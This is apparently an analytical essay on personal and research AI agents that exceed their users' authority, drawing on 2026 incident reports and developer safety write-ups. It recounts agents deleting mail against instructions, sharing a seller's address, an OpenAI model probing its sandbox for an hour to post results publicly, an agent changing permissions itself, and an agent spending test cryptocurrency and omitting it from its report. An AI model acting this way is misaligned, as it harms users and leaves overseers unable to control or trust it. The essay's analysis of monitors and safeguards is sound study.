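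In the best-known case with a personal assistant, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked OpenClaw in February 2026 to look at her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her real one it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

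Yue had told the agent that she wanted to approve the deletions, so it did not have to infer this. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure occurred during compaction, when the software shortens a long history to fit in the model's working memory. The larger inbox made compaction necessary, and the rule about waiting for her approval was apparently lost. On this account, the cause was faulty execution that appeared only with the larger inbox, which would explain why weeks of testing on a small one had revealed no problem.

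Yue later asked whether the agent remembered the rule, and it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it" (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026). The reply is poor evidence that the agent knowingly ignored the rule. Yue's question reminded the model of the rule, and a language model can write a plausible apology without any record of why it acted.

Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, since those messages were new. They may not have reached the model while it was working, or it may have read them and continued. Neither would be a case of misreading what Yue wanted, since the first would be another software fault and the second would be ignoring a limit.

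Archived mail is easy to restore, and many mail services keep deleted messages for a while, but how much Yue recovered is unclear.

### An address sent to everyone who made an offer

Matt Robb, who makes technology videos, had the opposite problem in September 2026. His agent did something he had permitted but didn't want. He had asked Muse, Meta's personal agent, to help sell some items on Facebook Marketplace. According to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, Muse prepared a message that included his pickup address. Robb chose "allow always" instead of "allow one time", expecting Muse to check with him before it shared the address, but it sent the message to "everyone that gave me an offer".

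Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* adds that Muse accepted a $600 offer for Robb's keyboard. Robb can refuse to complete the sale, but strangers have already learned where he lives. Meta said that the agent had not breached its privacy controls and that the company would make the permission prompt clearer.

I think the agent misread what Robb wanted. A seller usually gives out an address after agreeing on a price, and a friend helping Robb would probably have waited for that without being told. Robb had given the agent permission to send the message, but that permission was a poor guide to when he would want it sent. Robb also misread the agent, so the fault lies partly in a prompt that let them understand his approval differently.

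### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Two of its examples are harder to classify.

In the first, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement. The researchers had told it to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access, prevented the submission, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and submitted its result publicly.

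Before it reached the barrier, the model may have misjudged which instruction took priority. Earlier models also tried to submit their results to GitHub, but gave up when they couldn't get through. The newer model was more persistent, so the same mistake had a worse result. The barrier was also new evidence of what the researchers wanted, and should have made an agent trying to infer their intentions less confident that they wanted the result on GitHub. I would therefore classify the submission as an ignored limit, even if it began with a misreading.

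OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it.

The second example comes from a later test of the model with new safeguards in place. Many of the model's search processes were stuck, and every new command hung. The model ran a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it could do so. The user would presumably have wanted the stuck processes cleared, but the command was far too broad.

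An agent can also read a need correctly and still exceed its authority. In *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vuppala describes a test of an office assistant built to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and a deadline was the next day. Nobody asked the agent to grant access, but it skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. The tester probably did need the dashboard, so a better guess about what they wanted would not have prevented the mistake. The agent's job was to file a request, and a user's urgent need does not give it the authority to approve one.

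Of these five cases, only Robb's is mainly about an agent misreading what someone wanted. Five cases are too few to estimate how common each cause is, and I chose them partly because their causes differ. But they show that improving an agent's theory of mind would not prevent several kinds of overstep.

### What developers have measured

OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model after incidents such as the GitHub submission. It found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, which fits Yue's case well. The company trained the model to retain them better, and reports that the model then followed its instructions for longer.

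The company also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of checking each one separately, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something the user would not have approved. If the monitor detects that the model may be bypassing a constraint, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before. The company judged everything they missed to be low in severity, including the command that would have ended every process. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

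That is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no rates for the original failures or for those that remained. The replays also covered kinds of failure that the company already knew about and had used to design its safeguards. A model doesn't always repeat a mistake in a replay, so some of the improvement could be chance. The first version of the monitor interrupted more often than necessary, and the company has been adjusting it since.

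Reuters reported in September 2026, following the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named it as an example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. The delay suggests the problem was serious, but it doesn't show how often the model overstepped or whether it had misunderstood its users when it did.

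SmarterArticles reports that in October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of several thousand test runs. Like the over-proactivity rates in HALO, this figure depends on which situations the researchers chose to test, so it doesn't show how often a personal assistant oversteps in everyday use.

Anthropic acknowledges that Duet can misread context, and Rooprai adds in *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* that it can misjudge urgency. Both are errors in anticipating what a user needs. A user deciding how much to delegate would want to know how often they happen.

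### What an assistant has to see

A proactive agent has to look through material before it knows whether any of it matters, while an agent that waits for requests needs only the information relevant to each one. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Simo presents this as an advantage, because each new data stream a user connects to ChatGPT lets the assistant take more actions. The benchmarks support her to some extent, since HALO's annotators accepted more responses from agents that had read the stored records first.

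The assistant also reads a great deal that it never uses. To notice one unpaid bill in an inbox, it may have to read messages about medical appointments and private quarrels, many from people who never agreed to let an assistant read them.

Jason Aten, a columnist for the magazine *Inc.*, installed Muse's Mac application and found that the agent could read all his text messages. He believed he had explicitly denied it access. According to Engadget, the application had copied the messages from his computer. A Meta executive replied that this happens only if the user opts in. Aten is certain he didn't, but argued that the design would be at fault even if he had clicked something without realising, because people shouldn't be surprised by this kind of access.

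Neither account suggests that Muse misunderstood what Aten needed help with. He objected to its access to the messages, whether or not it ever used them. A study that scores only an agent's offers would miss this harm.

When someone disconnects an app from a dot, the dot stops reading it but keeps the memories it has saved. Search Engine Journal found that users could not view or edit those memories individually. They could only reset the dot, which also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks. So a user can't find and correct the one wrong belief behind a series of unwanted suggestions.

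Agents can also pass on information while doing something the user did request. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has acknowledged 53 cases in which agents uploaded user-provided images to outside image-hosting sites. This happened during research and evaluation. The links were unlisted, so people couldn't find them by searching but could open them if they had the address. An agent may treat such a site as a convenient place to put a file, even though the person in the photograph would consider the image published.

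### Limits, previews and undo

The theory suggested that an agent should first check which actions it may take and only then weigh its guess. The strongest product limits work this way. Duet may not move money between accounts no matter how confident it is, and a dot doing unprompted research has no tool for sending a message. Yue's rule was only a sentence in the model's instructions, so compaction could remove it, whereas a restriction in the surrounding software would have stayed in place.

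Users can write their own rules, though the agent is less certain to follow them. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends telling a dot that a budget is a spending limit, not permission to buy, and that approval of one message does not cover later ones. Each rule guards against a plausible misreading, and the second would have addressed Robb's problem. The article also recommends having the agent draft messages without sending them. But a model has to remember and interpret these instructions, as with Yue's.

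Narrower requests also help. OpenAI advises ChatGPT agent users to avoid requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", which give the agent access to everything and almost no information about which actions the person would welcome. The advice is sensible, but following it means users do in advance some of the work that proactive assistants are supposed to do for them.

OpenAI also tries to shape the model's own judgement through its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, under a revised version the model should check with the user when it finds a new opportunity the user might want. The revision also lets users override the principle of controlling side effects, which they couldn't do before.

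Asking for approval has a drawback too. OpenAI reports that about 7% of a sample of its coding agents' actions fell outside the agents' default limits, and that an automatic reviewer approved about 99% of those. A person making the same decisions would have answered roughly a hundred prompts for each action they refused. Few people would still be reading carefully by then, and some would choose "allow always" to make the prompts stop.

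The company addresses this by having the automatic reviewer decide most cases and ask the user about only a few. Similarly, Duet shows the user what it plans to do before sending a message or making a payment, while a classifier automatically approves many other actions. This saves the user's attention, but it makes the result depend on a second model's judgement of what the user would allow. The sample is only an illustration and doesn't show whether the reviewer's decisions were right.

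Previews let a person correct an agent's wrong guess before it has any effect, as long as they show the relevant details. Robb's agent had prepared a message containing his address, but he misunderstood when it would go out and to whom. A preview that listed the recipients and showed that the agent would send the same message to every future bidder would have given him a better chance of noticing the misunderstanding.

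An agent can reasonably act with less confidence when its mistakes are easy to undo, because a wrong guess does less harm. An assistant could archive mail instead of deleting it, or save a calendar entry as a proposal. In HALO, annotators often accepted a draft or reminder when they rejected a completed action. But an action can be undone only if its effects stay within the user's own accounts. OpenAI closed its model's submission almost immediately, but by then contestants had already copied the method. Undoing a calendar change doesn't restore the user's trust either, as participants' reactions to an unauthorised but harmless entry showed.

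The user also needs to be able to stop the agent remotely. Yue understood what was going wrong and had clear authority to stop the agent, but she could not do so from her phone.

I don't know of any experiment that has compared these remedies in a deployed product. The evidence for them comes from single incidents, the makers' own tests and the benchmarks. A company could learn more by randomly giving some users previews that list every recipient, then comparing how many messages each group regrets sending.

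### What incident reports leave out

Mint cites a database kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By May 2026, the database contained 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. We can't calculate the risk of such an incident from that count without knowing how many tasks agents had completed by then. The count may also rise because more people use agents or report problems, even if each agent is becoming more reliable.

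Which incidents become known depends partly on who they happen to. Yue's lost mail made the news largely because her job is to keep AI under control, and Robb already had an audience. Someone without such a job or audience might just restore their mail and turn the agent off. Companies learn of many more failures but choose which to describe. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and six initial reports. The framework could make these choices more consistent, but outsiders still can't tell how many cases the company examined and didn't publish.

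Users may not notice some incidents. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. Anyone who relied on that report would have seen a successful task.

First accounts can also be wrong about the cause. Robb initially said that Muse had shared his address without permission, but later realised he had given permission. A database that recorded only his first post would say the agent ignored a limit, when it had misread what he wanted. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with a summary marked as AI-generated, describes the agent as ignoring Yue's safety rule. That is what happened from her point of view, but the wording doesn't distinguish between an agent that disregarded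 the rule and one that had lost it.

Finally, people report agents that did too much far more readily than agents that did too little. Users can see that an assistant deleted their mail, but they may never find out that it noticed a missed deadline and stayed silent.
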